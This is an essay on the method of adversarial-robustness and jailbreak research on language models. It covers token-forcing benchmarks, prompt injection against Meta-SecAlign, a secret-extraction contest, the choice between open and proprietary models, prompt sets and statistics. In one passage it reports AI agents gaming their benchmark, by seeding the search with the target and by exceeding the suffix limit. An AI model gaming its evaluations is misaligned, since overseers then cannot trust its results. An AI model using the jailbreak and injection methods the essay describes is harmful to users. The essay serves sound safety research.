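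The agent worked on three small open-weight models in turn: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For comparison, the team took 25 of the older methods and ran 100 rounds of automatic tuning on each, all on the Qwen model. They then tested the algorithms on new random targets and on two further models. The agent's 82nd version had an average loss of 1.85, against 2.51 for the best tuned older method. (These look like averages per token, because a sum over ten random tokens would start at around 100.) The averages hide large differences between models:

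| Model | Agent's version 82 | Best older method on this model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.49 | 3.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.33 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B (not used in development) | 1.41 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B (not used in development) | 0.77 | 2.01 |

The right-hand column favours the older methods because it shows the best of dozens of them for each model. But the new algorithm's lead comes from Qwen and Llama-3. The new algorithm did slightly worse than plain GCG on Llama-2, which the agent had used for 44 of its experiments.

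The team then tried the algorithms on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted material. They used 50 ordinary user instructions and a budget of 10^18 FLOPs per attack, and counted an attack as successful if the model output the word "Hacked" instead of doing what the user had asked. Version 82 succeeded on all 50, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. On the 8B version of the model, the agent's best algorithm reached 84%, and one written by another agent, Kimi K2.6, reached 92%. Neither Meta-SecAlign nor prompt injection was used in developing these algorithms.

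This is good evidence that an optimiser's quality can transfer to a new model and a new setting. It also supports an assumption behind the proposal, that automated attacks on language models are weak mainly because their search algorithms are weak. But the new setting was still token forcing, with white-box access and one fixed word as the target. The attacker did not need to elicit a detailed harmful answer, which forcing an opening often fails to produce, or a series of actions by an agent. A method's rank on random tokens also does not predict its strength as a jailbreak. Best-of-N and REINFORCE-GCG were both effective in the jailbreak studies described earlier, but they came 30th and 31st of the 33 older methods after the team had removed their judges. *Claudini* warns against using such ranks to judge the original attacks.

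The agents also found ways to score well without searching better. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 started its search from a 15-token suffix that already contained the ten-token target. This version's loss on new targets was 0.04, far below anything else in the Qwen comparison, but it did worse than the tuned older methods against Meta-SecAlign-70B. In a separate run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and reused earlier solutions, which lowered the loss on the development example but did not help on new ones. Automatic checks encourage such shortcuts, so a proxy benchmark needs fixed rules about the starting point and a second task to confirm the ranking.

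### What a simple goal leaves out

Schwinn and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Real attackers rarely face a model without other defences around it. Filters screen its input and output, and monitors look for suspicious behaviour such as an unusual number of requests. Many of these filters detect harmful text by its meaning. Random tokens have no meaning, so forcing a model to produce them doesn't test these filters.

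People have also found weaknesses that optimisers missed. In 2024, putting a harmful request in the past tense jailbroke most leading models, and in another study polite phrasing was enough. A researcher who only ran token-forcing searches would have had no reason to try either. Similarly, image defences that resisted small pixel changes could fail against a simple change of colours or a printed patch. Models also improve so quickly that the answer to a small, well-defined problem may be obsolete soon after someone finds it.

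These are good reasons to keep realistic testing, and Schwinn and colleagues offer simple goals only as a complement to it. But the objection about filters applies more to testing bare models than to using checkable goals. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports a contest in which teams hid a secret string in a chatbot's standing instructions and defended it with further instructions, a filtering program and a second language model. The organisers accepted 44 of 72 defences after checking that the chatbots still did ordinary tasks. Over 137,063 chats, attackers extracted the secret from each of the 44 at least once.

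An attack counted as successful when the attacker submitted the right secret. Searching the responses for the secret would have missed some leaks, because attackers got the chatbot to disguise it in ways the filters didn't catch. The submission check still mislabeled a few chats. For example, some attackers collected the secret one character at a time over several chats, but only the last chat counted as a success.

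A goal can also be easy to check but worthless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this definition without error, but the resulting ASR would not measure safety. Developers do want to prevent slurs, though slurs are a small part of what people mean by harm. Random tokens are no closer to harm than "hibiscus" is, so they are useful only for testing search algorithms, and only to the extent that results like the one on Meta-SecAlign show that algorithms that search better on random tokens also search better elsewhere.

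### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues, in their position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reach a similar recommendation from a gloomier starting point. The field spent a decade on "toy" problems such as small pixel changes and did not solve them. It has since moved to problems that are harder to define, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and they warn that another decade may pass without meaningful progress. Besides jailbreaks, they examine five areas:

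- *Models that resist retraining* are meant to stay safe even if an attacker fine-tunes them. The attacker can change both the input and the model, and the tester has to search a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions.
- *Poisoning* means planting training data that changes how a model behaves. Against classifiers, the attacker tied a trigger to a wrong label. Against language models, the aim may be something as vague as spreading misinformation, and later stages of training can overwrite the effect. A clean comparison requires training a second model, which can cost millions of dollars.
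- In *prompt injection*, the goal is often clear, such as making an agent send an email. But a rigorous test needs a realistic environment for the agent to act in.
- *Membership inference* asks whether a particular text was in the training data. The web is full of near-copies, so the question no longer has a sharp answer. A model may know much of the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopedia pages alone.
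- *Unlearning* used to mean removing the influence of one data point, for which exact methods exist. Developers now want to remove whole topics, such as bioweapons, and keep neighbouring ones, such as virology. A model that no longer produces the information may still contain it.

Prompt injection is the most informative of these cases for judging Schwinn and colleagues' proposal. Some agent benchmarks can check success exactly from the state of a simulated environment, yet Rando and colleagues find that prompt injection presents nearly all the same difficulties as jailbreaks. A checkable goal makes the result easier to score, but it doesn't limit what the attacker may write, make a strong attack easier to find, or settle what should count as an attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output without revealing a new vulnerability. GPT-5.5's shortcut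 on random tokens worked in much the same way.

Rando and colleagues also respond to several more hopeful views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security. They grant that this may be true, but note that the field could have defined toy problems for language models too, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix, and has largely avoided them. Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never give instructions for explosives, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Others point out that newer models are harder to break. Rando and colleagues answer that this is progress on the average case, and that most models still produce harmful output under some attack.

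*Claudini* weakens one part of this case, Rando and colleagues' description of automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random. The agents' algorithms did far better than that on a model hardened against prompt injection. But the task was narrow and formal, which is the kind Rando and colleagues recommend.

They advise each paper to state which of two purposes it serves, and readers to judge it accordingly. A paper meant to expose a real vulnerability can use a loosely defined goal if the potential harm is clear and immediate. A paper meant to advance scientific understanding should study a formal, well-defined sub-problem, where researchers can measure progress and build on one another's results. Such problems may still be very hard, as defending against small pixel changes in images turned out to be.

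If the imagined researcher wants to warn the developer that its model will help with fraud and weapons, she needs real harmful requests and people to read the answers. If she wants to show that her rewriting attack searches better than earlier attacks, she could run them all against a set of models that hide keys and count the keys each attack extracts. She could then repeat the comparison on a more realistic task to see whether the ranking holds.

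## Choose between open-weight and proprietary models

A researcher who wants to warn a developer about its product has to attack that product. To compare search algorithms, she can use any model that supports them, but an open-weight model is almost always the better choice. The choice is harder when researchers want to report a finding about a well-known chatbot and also want others to be able to check it and build on it.

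### What each kind of model allows

With an open-weight model, a researcher can keep a copy of the exact version she tested, so anyone can rerun the experiment years later and get the same results, apart from small numerical differences. She can compute gradients, which GCG needs. She also controls decoding, so she can set the temperature and sample a thousand responses to every prompt. She can test the model with and without a filter in front of it to see what the filter contributes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such models as a dependable base that providers can't change or withdraw.

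Developers who release a model's weights often don't fully disclose how they trained it. Of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with a full recipe for its training data. A researcher often can't find out what safety training a model had, or whether its training data included her test prompts.

Proprietary models are worth testing because many people use them and because they come with safeguards that weights alone lack. Their developers can monitor use, screen text with classifiers and ban abusive users. As AISI points out, these measures require control over access to the model, so nobody can enforce them on every copy of an open-weight model. A test through the product includes all the provider's safeguards that a real attacker would have to get past.

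### How a proprietary result decays

Providers withdraw models quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released on 29 September 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the model on 30 November 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI is due to remove six dated versions on 11 December 2026, including the GPT-5 of August 2025 and the o3 of April 2025. Private DevOps warns that requests for any of the six will then return an error. The lifetimes of these three models, about 14, 16 and 20 months, leave little time to run a study, get it through review and let others repeat it. Anthropic acknowledges that retirements take away models that researchers need for ongoing and comparative studies.

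Even while a model is available, its name may be ambiguous. OpenAI offers dated versions such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 alongside undated names such as gpt-5-mini, which can point to different versions over time. After OpenAI announced the end of that dated version, a developer asked whether the undated name would keep working and which model it would then point to (*Clarification needed*, on OpenAI's forum). Cloud platforms also set their own upgrade schedules. Standard deployments of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure were to start upgrading automatically on 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement date, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. Researchers who ran an experiment across that upgrade could have tested two models and reported the results as if they came from one.

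A dated model name doesn't guarantee that the safeguards around the model stay the same. Developers of closed models can improve these safeguards as people find weaknesses, which is good for users but means an attack can stop working while the version stays the same. Researchers also can't fully control the decoding, because most proprietary interfaces offer no way to force the same response every time, as Schwinn and colleagues note.

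### When a filter may explain the failure

Some proprietary models soon resisted the suffixes that Zou and colleagues had found on open-weight models in 2023, and at least three changes could explain why. The developer may have retrained the model to refuse harmful requests even when a suffix of this kind follows them. It may have added a filter against improbable-looking text, in which case a fluently worded attack might still work. Or it may have blocked only the published strings, so a new search would find others. Running new attacks from outside might not reveal which change the developer made, because a suffix found on one model can fail on another for reasons unrelated to any defence.

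The explanation matters because it changes what to expect from the next attack. Suppose one product has a filter that stops 90% of attack prompts, and its model answers half of the rest, giving an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%. Another product has no filter, and its model answers 5% of the same prompts. Through the interface, the two look equally robust. But if an attacker learns to evade the filter and the first model still answers half of the prompts it receives, the first product's ASR will rise to 50% while the second's stays at 5%.

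Testers with enough access can separate the model from its safeguards. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart CAISI ran the American closed models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, to measure the most these models could do. By contrast, the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports. Capability rankings can also include more than the bare model, and Mozilla notes that one widely used index scores two leading proprietary models as deployed systems with fallbacks. A model's name in a table of results may therefore refer to the bare model or to a whole product, and a robustness paper should specify which.

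Researchers may also lose access to a proprietary model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because their developers often update or withdraw them without notice, and partly because submitting harmful text for judging frequently triggered account suspensions. (The first reason is now overstated for dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies announce retirements in advance.) Such interruptions can bias a result as well as delay it. If the provider reacts most strongly to the most harmful text, the ASR will be measured on a milder set of requests than the researcher planned.

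### How far behind open models are

Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers need proprietary models less and less as open ones catch up. They also give the counter-argument that open models may always lag and academics may rediscover mistakes that companies have already fixed.

By late 2026, open-weight models lagged proprietary ones in general capability by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with a score of 337. A proprietary model had first reached that score 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and by this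 measure it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measurements are broadly similar. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. On cyber skills, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for a newer open model. Public benchmarks may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a gap of four to six months where the test data were public and eight to ten where they were private.

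A few months can also make a large difference to what a model can do. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, it did not achieve the most severe type of software exploit in any of 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

A lag of this size is tolerable for much robustness research, because a study of today's best proprietary model will itself be months old by the time it appears. The bigger limitation is that researchers often attack open models far smaller than the leading ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, chosen partly because they could be tested efficiently on a large scale. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. Schwinn and colleagues defend the use of small models by arguing that making even a 7-billion-parameter model robust is still an unsolved problem. That is a good reason to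 develop attacks and defences on small models, but it doesn't support claims about what an attacker could get out of a leading model.

### Their safeguards are much less similar

Open models have come closer to proprietary ones in capability than in safeguards. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow cyber tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. A model that never refuses requests on these topics is useless as a target for jailbreak research on them, because there is no refusal to overcome.

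Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better target. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% under adversarial attack. A test using only the direct requests would have rated it almost perfectly safe.

Proprietary products are also vulnerable. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. But developers of proprietary products can patch a jailbreak or add another layer of screening, while an open model's developer can't do that to copies people have already downloaded. Schwinn and colleagues' argument therefore holds for questions about models, but open models are a poor substitute when the question is about deployed systems. Schwinn and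 colleagues accept that whole proprietary pipelines need testing.

### Middle ways

A researcher can rebuild the missing layers around an open model. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. The researcher can then switch the filter on and off and measure how often an attack gets past each layer, though she won't know how closely her setup resembles a commercial pipeline.

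Researchers can also test the same open model with and without its provider's filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, where a filter was active, with the official weights on another company's servers, where none was. The model's reasoning mode was on in the first set-up and off in the second, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. The design would come much closer to isolating it if the reasoning mode and other settings matched.

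Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies offer research interfaces that keep a model version available and unchanged for a guaranteed period. Ordinary commercial terms now provide some of this stability. Anthropic publishes dates before which it does not plan to retire its active models. Two of these dates fall exactly a year after the releases of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the minimum appears to be about a year. But Anthropic labels the dates tentative, and they can differ on cloud platforms. Its firmer promise is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models in the long term, and hopes to make past models available again. If it does, researchers could repeat experiments that they cannot repeat today.

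OpenAI's notice periods vary by type of model. It gave six months' notice for the dated GPT-5 versions and three for chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists as removed in February 2026. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, according to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, and safety concerns can shorten any of these periods. Building a study on a preview model is therefore a considerable risk.

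Both companies also give approved users special access, but this may not help a robustness researcher much. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 announced two tiers of Daybreak, a programme for approved defenders who look for and fix vulnerabilities in systems they have permission to test. That work differs from attacking the model itself. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 to approved customers, and endoflife.date, which tracks the lifetimes of software products, lists no published retirement date for it, so even an approved researcher could not plan for its retirement.

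A research interface could also expose intermediate signals, such as token probabilities or a flag that shows whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model itself. The flag alone would have resolved much of the uncertainty about Zou and colleagues' suffixes. But the flag would also help attackers work on one layer of defense at a time, so providers would probably have to restrict it to vetted researchers.

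Until such access is common, the most practical approach is a paired design. The researcher develops her attack on several open-weight models from different families, where she can tune it freely. She then freezes the attack, the prompts, the number of responses and the judge, and runs everything once on a dated proprietary version, preferably with the provider's permission. If she kept adjusting the attack after seeing the results, the run would no longer test whether the attack carries over from open models. She also sends the prompts without the attack through the same interface, and repeats a small fixed set of them at the start and end of the run. A clear difference between the two sets of responses would suggest that the system changed during the run.

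A successful attack on a proprietary model is more informative than a failed one. If the attack succeeds and the researcher has saved the responses, she has shown that the version she tested was vulnerable on that date, which remains true after the provider withdraws it. If the attack fails, the cause may be the model, a filter or poor transfer from the model on which the attack was developed, so she should report the result as inconclusive.

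| Claim | What to test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| One search algorithm is stronger than another | Several small open-weight models from different families | The ranking may not hold on larger models |
| A defence built into the weights resists attack | Open-weight models, with white-box access | An attack without gradients may be too weak |
| A leading model would give attackers useful help | A leading open-weight model or a dated proprietary version | Small models can't support this claim |
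| An attack developed on open models also works on a product | The paired design | A failure is inconclusive |
| A product is vulnerable now | The product itself, with its safeguards on | Record the date, version and platform, and keep the responses |
| A filter, rather than the model, stops an attack | The same open-weight model with and without the filter, or a proprietary one with the provider's help | Change nothing except the filter |
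| A product's new version is more robust than the old one | Both dated versions, in the same week | The filters may differ too, and the test is impossible once the provider withdraws the old version |

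## Choose the prompts and work out how many are needed

A researcher's base prompts are meant to represent a much larger population of harmful requests. They can misrepresent it if there are too few of them, if some aren't harmful, or if the defence was trained on very similar prompts.

### How researchers build prompt sets

Researchers often take their prompts from a few public sets. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench together with GCG in 2023. They wrote 50 harmful instructions themselves, then repeatedly showed five examples to an uncensored language model and asked it for ten more. Their paper puts the total at 500, though later papers count 520. This method is quick, but it produces many near-copies. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 ask how to make a bomb. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted only 58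 requests after removing duplicates.

Mazeika's team wrote their own set, HarmBench, by hand. They had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of four AI companies, used the summary as a guide, and removed or changed requests that many people might make for good reasons. HarmBench has 510 requests, of which 400 are text only and 110 refer to an image. A hundred of the text requests are for copyrighted material, and another hundred come with specific context, such as a profile of a voter to mislead. The context makes the answers harder to find elsewhere. One team member searched Google for answers to a sample of 20 AdvBench requests and 20 contextual ones, and found answers to half of the AdvBench requests but none of the contextual ones.

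Souly and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests, each of which anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes responses easy to check and safe to publish, but it also means that a jailbroken model's answers to these requests give an attacker little that a search engine wouldn't. HarmBench's contextual requests are closer to what a real attacker would want from a model, but they are harder to score.

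*JailbreakBench* (2024) has only 100 requests, to keep evaluations fast. Of these, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, and 55 are new. Each request has a harmless counterpart for measuring over-refusal, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026).

### The mix of prompts changes the score

When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG against Vicuna 7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 90% on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, 80% on the contextual ones and 2% on the copyright ones. The copyright rate was so low partly because the model had to reproduce the protected text, whereas an attempt counted as success on the other requests. The ASR across all three types was 65.5%. A researcher who left out the copyright requests would have reported 86.7% for the same attack and model.

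Many researchers test on only part of a prompt set. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, including two by members of their own team. They found that papers often describe the selection poorly or not at all. Using fewer prompts saves computing, but the next team has to rerun every earlier method on its own selection to get a fair comparison. Small selections are still used. Nguyen and colleagues tested their eight attacks on 50 AdvBench prompts, though they reused a selection from earlier work and explained that it removes near-duplicates.

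### "Harmful" prompts that aren't

Some prompts can't measure safety. Souly and colleagues found one that asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Another asks about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers it.

The 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues used to compare 17 jailbreaks show how much this can distort a result. There are ten prompts for each of 16 categories of use that major providers restrict. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the unaltered prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and concluded that a model could answer many of them without violating any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. One prompt on adult content, for instance, asks how the subscription model of adult websites works.

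Chouldechova's team then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for one prompt and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, such as write campaign material for particular groups, without asking it to do so. A model that says yes and asks for details has produced nothing harmful. In the sample responses that Chu's team published, Llama 3 refused the one prompt that was a clear violation. Yet Chu's team had reported that jailbreaks on political activities reached their highest ASR, over 80%, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova's team calls this conclusion misleading. Their classification covers only one category and involves judgement, but it is hard to call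 all ten prompts violations even on a generous reading.

Harmless prompts raise the ASR and shrink the measured differences between models. Suppose 30% of the prompts are harmless and every model answers them. A model that answers 10% of the harmful prompts will have a measured ASR of 37%, and one that answers 50% will have 65%. The measured gap is 28 percentage points, but the gap on harmful prompts is 40. Adding more prompts with the same share of harmless ones would reduce the random error in the ASR but would not correct this bias.

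Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues therefore recommend using only requests that most or all developers would want their models to refuse. StrongREJECT comes close, because Souly's team chose six categories that five providers all forbid and kept only prompts that the latest models from the major providers refused. But such a set leaves out contested requests, where developers' policies differ, and its prompts aren't necessarily realistic. Most public sets consist of short, single questions in English. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety helps explain why simple tricks, such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense, have worked so well.

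### How precise one success rate is

Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, an ASR of 50%. Another 150 prompts from the same population would probably give a slightly different figure. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate in the whole population. They use the Clopper-Pearson method, which sets each limit using a 2.5% probability. If the true rate were 41.7%, the attack would succeed on 75 or more prompts only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 58.3%, the attack would succeed on 75 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

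Unless the ASR is close to 0 or 1, a simpler formula gives nearly the same interval:

ASR ± 1.96 × √( ASR × (1 − ASR) / n )

where n is the number of prompts. The margin is widest at an ASR of 50%:

| Prompts | Where this number occurs | Margin at an ASR of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Smallest evaluation listed by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues | ± 15.5 points |
| 50 | Nguyen and colleagues | ± 13.9 |
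| 100 | JailbreakBench | ± 9.8 |
| 159 | Best-of-N | ± 7.8 |
| 313 | StrongREJECT | ± 5.5 |
| 400 | HarmBench, text only | ± 4.9 |
| 520 | AdvBench | ± 4.3 |

The last row understates the margin. The formula assumes that each prompt provides independent evidence, but a model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse another. If the model always treated near-copies alike, AdvBench would provide no more information than its 58 distinct requests, and the margin would be about 13 points.

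The formula also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. Nobody draws them that way, so the interval understates the true uncertainty. Sampling more responses to each prompt gives a better estimate of how often that prompt works, but no information about requests that aren't on the list.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Few papers on jailbreaks report the uncertainty in their results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out a statistical approach to language-model evaluations, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues also support reporting error bars. Researchers can use the same statistical methods to work out in advance how many prompts they need.

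Suppose one attack has a true success rate of 50% and another 60%. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*), using a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when the attacks are equally good. If she tests each attack on its own random sample of prompts, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so she should plan for about 390 prompts per attack. With only 100 per attack, she would miss the difference about seven times in ten. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, and telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 prompts per attack, three times as many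 as AdvBench contains.

She can often use fewer prompts if she runs both attacks on the same ones. Some requests are easy for almost any attack and others are hard for all of them, so with separate samples, one attack may get more of the easy ones by chance. Sharing the prompts removes this imbalance, and only the prompts on which the attacks disagree affect the comparison. Suppose only the better attack succeeds on 15% of the prompts, and only the worse one on another 5%. The difference is still ten points, but about 150 prompts are now enough. The reduction depends on how often the attacks agree. If their successes are independent, she again needs about 390, though she can use the same 390 for both.

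In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues tested the differences between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using scores they read off a chart. On StrongREJECT, o1 behaved correctly on 274 of 313 prompts and Claude on 247, a gap that would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time if the models were equally good. When people checked the responses, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, o1 answered 232 of 250 and Claude 222, a gap that would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The public data therefore didn't establish both improvements, although Beyer's team considers OpenAI's overall findings sound because OpenAI also used larger internal sets.

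But their test treats the two models' results as independent, even though both models received the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 18 prompts and Claude 28. The probability of such a gap by chance would be about 0.2% if o1's 18 were all among Claude's 28, but about 14% if the two models failed on entirely different prompts. Readers can't tell from the totals how many prompts both models refused, so researchers should publish the result for every prompt.

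### When the test leaks into the training

A defence can score well because its developers trained it on the prompts that others later use to test it, or on close variants of them. This can easily happen by accident because the public prompt sets overlap. For example, a team that trains on AdvBench and tests on JailbreakBench has trained on the source of 18 of the 100 test requests.

Leakage can also come from the target phrases that attacks try to force. Nearly all of HarmBench's targets begin with the same agreeable opening. Mazeika and colleagues released a defence called R2D2 with the benchmark, which trains a model while GCG attacks it. GCG keeps updating a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with a target phrase. The training makes the target phrases less probable and a fixed refusal more probable, with some ordinary instruction data to keep the model useful. The table compares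 the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without the defence:

| Attack | Does it optimise for the target phrase? | ASR on Zephyr 7B | ASR with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks | Yes | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot, in which a model writes prompts from earlier examples | Yes, when choosing examples | 62.0% | 43.5% |
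| PAIR | Not much | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, a branching relative of PAIR | Not much | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| Fixed human-written jailbreaks | No | 66.0% | 13.6% |

Anyone who tested R2D2 only with GCG would have thought the problem nearly solved. Mazeika and colleagues attribute R2D2's weak results to attacks that differ from the one used in training. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues blame leakage, because R2D2 had learned to avoid the phrases that GCG and AutoDAN target. The AutoDAN results support their explanation, since AutoDAN searches quite differently from GCG but has the same targets. The results for human-written jailbreaks fit less well, because these jailbreaks have no target phrase and R2D2 still stopped most of them. Running GCG against R2D2 with differently worded targets would be a more direct test.

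Beyer's team found some further evidence that defences learn the phrase itself. They asked several models for a blog post about a software library and measured the probability each model assigned to the usual agreeable opening. Several models with added safety training gave it an extremely low probability, even though the request was harmless. The test used a single prompt, but it suggests that an attack aimed at that opening will make such models look safer than they are.

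The basic remedy is to decide in advance which prompts are for development and which are for testing. HarmBench reserves 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning attacks or defences on the test requests or on others with the same meaning. Excluding requests with the same meaning is important because a random split of AdvBench would almost certainly put requests for bomb-making instructions on both sides. Attacks also need to be tested on requests that were not used to optimise them. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. On Llama-2, the ASR fell only from 88% to 84%, so the suffix had not merely adapted to the requests used to find it.

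A split doesn't stop developers from training on test prompts once they are public. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that the maintainers of a prompt set release new test prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter. Scores from different releases would be comparable only if the prompts were equally difficult, so researchers would need to rerun some older models on each new release.

### When a small set is enough

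Large prompt sets take a lot of computing time. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a high-end A100 processor to attack one prompt with GCG on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 390 prompts take 130 hours for each model, and 50 prompts take about 17 hours. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues concede that demanding larger sets could shut out academic groups and slow the testing of new ideas.

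Small prompt sets are enough to detect large effects. In the imagined experiment, the defence cut the ASR from 40% to 5%, and the formula above gives about 20 prompts per condition for a difference of that size. An attack that succeeds on all 50 of 50 prompts has a 95% interval of about 93% to 100%, which is enough to show that the model is vulnerable. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the rewriting attack's 32-point lead over DeepInception is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 50 prompts.

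Careful selection may also reduce the number of prompts needed. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues cite work in which 100 well-chosen questions closely predicted models' scores on a general knowledge test with over 15,000. It is less clear that this would work for jailbreaks, because a new attack can change which prompts are hard.

Their compromise is for each new set to include a small, fixed selection for development, while papers would still be expected to use the full set for their main claims. They see a risk that reviewers will come to accept results on the small selection as sufficient. Under this compromise, the imagined researcher would tune her attack on the development prompts and use the results to estimate how large a difference to expect and how often the methods disagree. She can then calculate how many test prompts she needs before she looks at any. If she can't use that many,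 she can still publish the result with its interval, but she shouldn't claim that one method is better when the data are insufficient to distinguish them.

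## Make the experiment repeatable

Suppose the imagined researcher publishes her result, and another team runs the same attack on the same open-weight model and prompts but gets an attack success rate (ASR) of 25% instead of 40%. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because a request passes through several processing steps before the model receives it. Papers often leave out settings for these steps that can shift an ASR by 15 points or more.

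Readers often can't tell which model a team used. Of the 72 security papers in *Chasing Shadows*, 53 did not describe their models precisely enough to identify them, and none of the 53 discussed the problem. A family name is not enough, because versions of the same model can differ in robustness. The same study ran 16 kinds of attack against two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 1,000 attempts on each to extract a secret key from the model's instructions. The ASR was 4.6% on one and 16.1% on the other. Open-weight models can also change under a fixed name, as Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did in 2024, so researchers need to record the commit ID, which identifies one exact version of the files.

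### Chat templates and system messages

A chat model reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A *chat template* produces that sequence by adding markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It may also add a *system message*, which gives the model standing instructions. Software libraries apply a template automatically, but not always the one the model's developer recommends.

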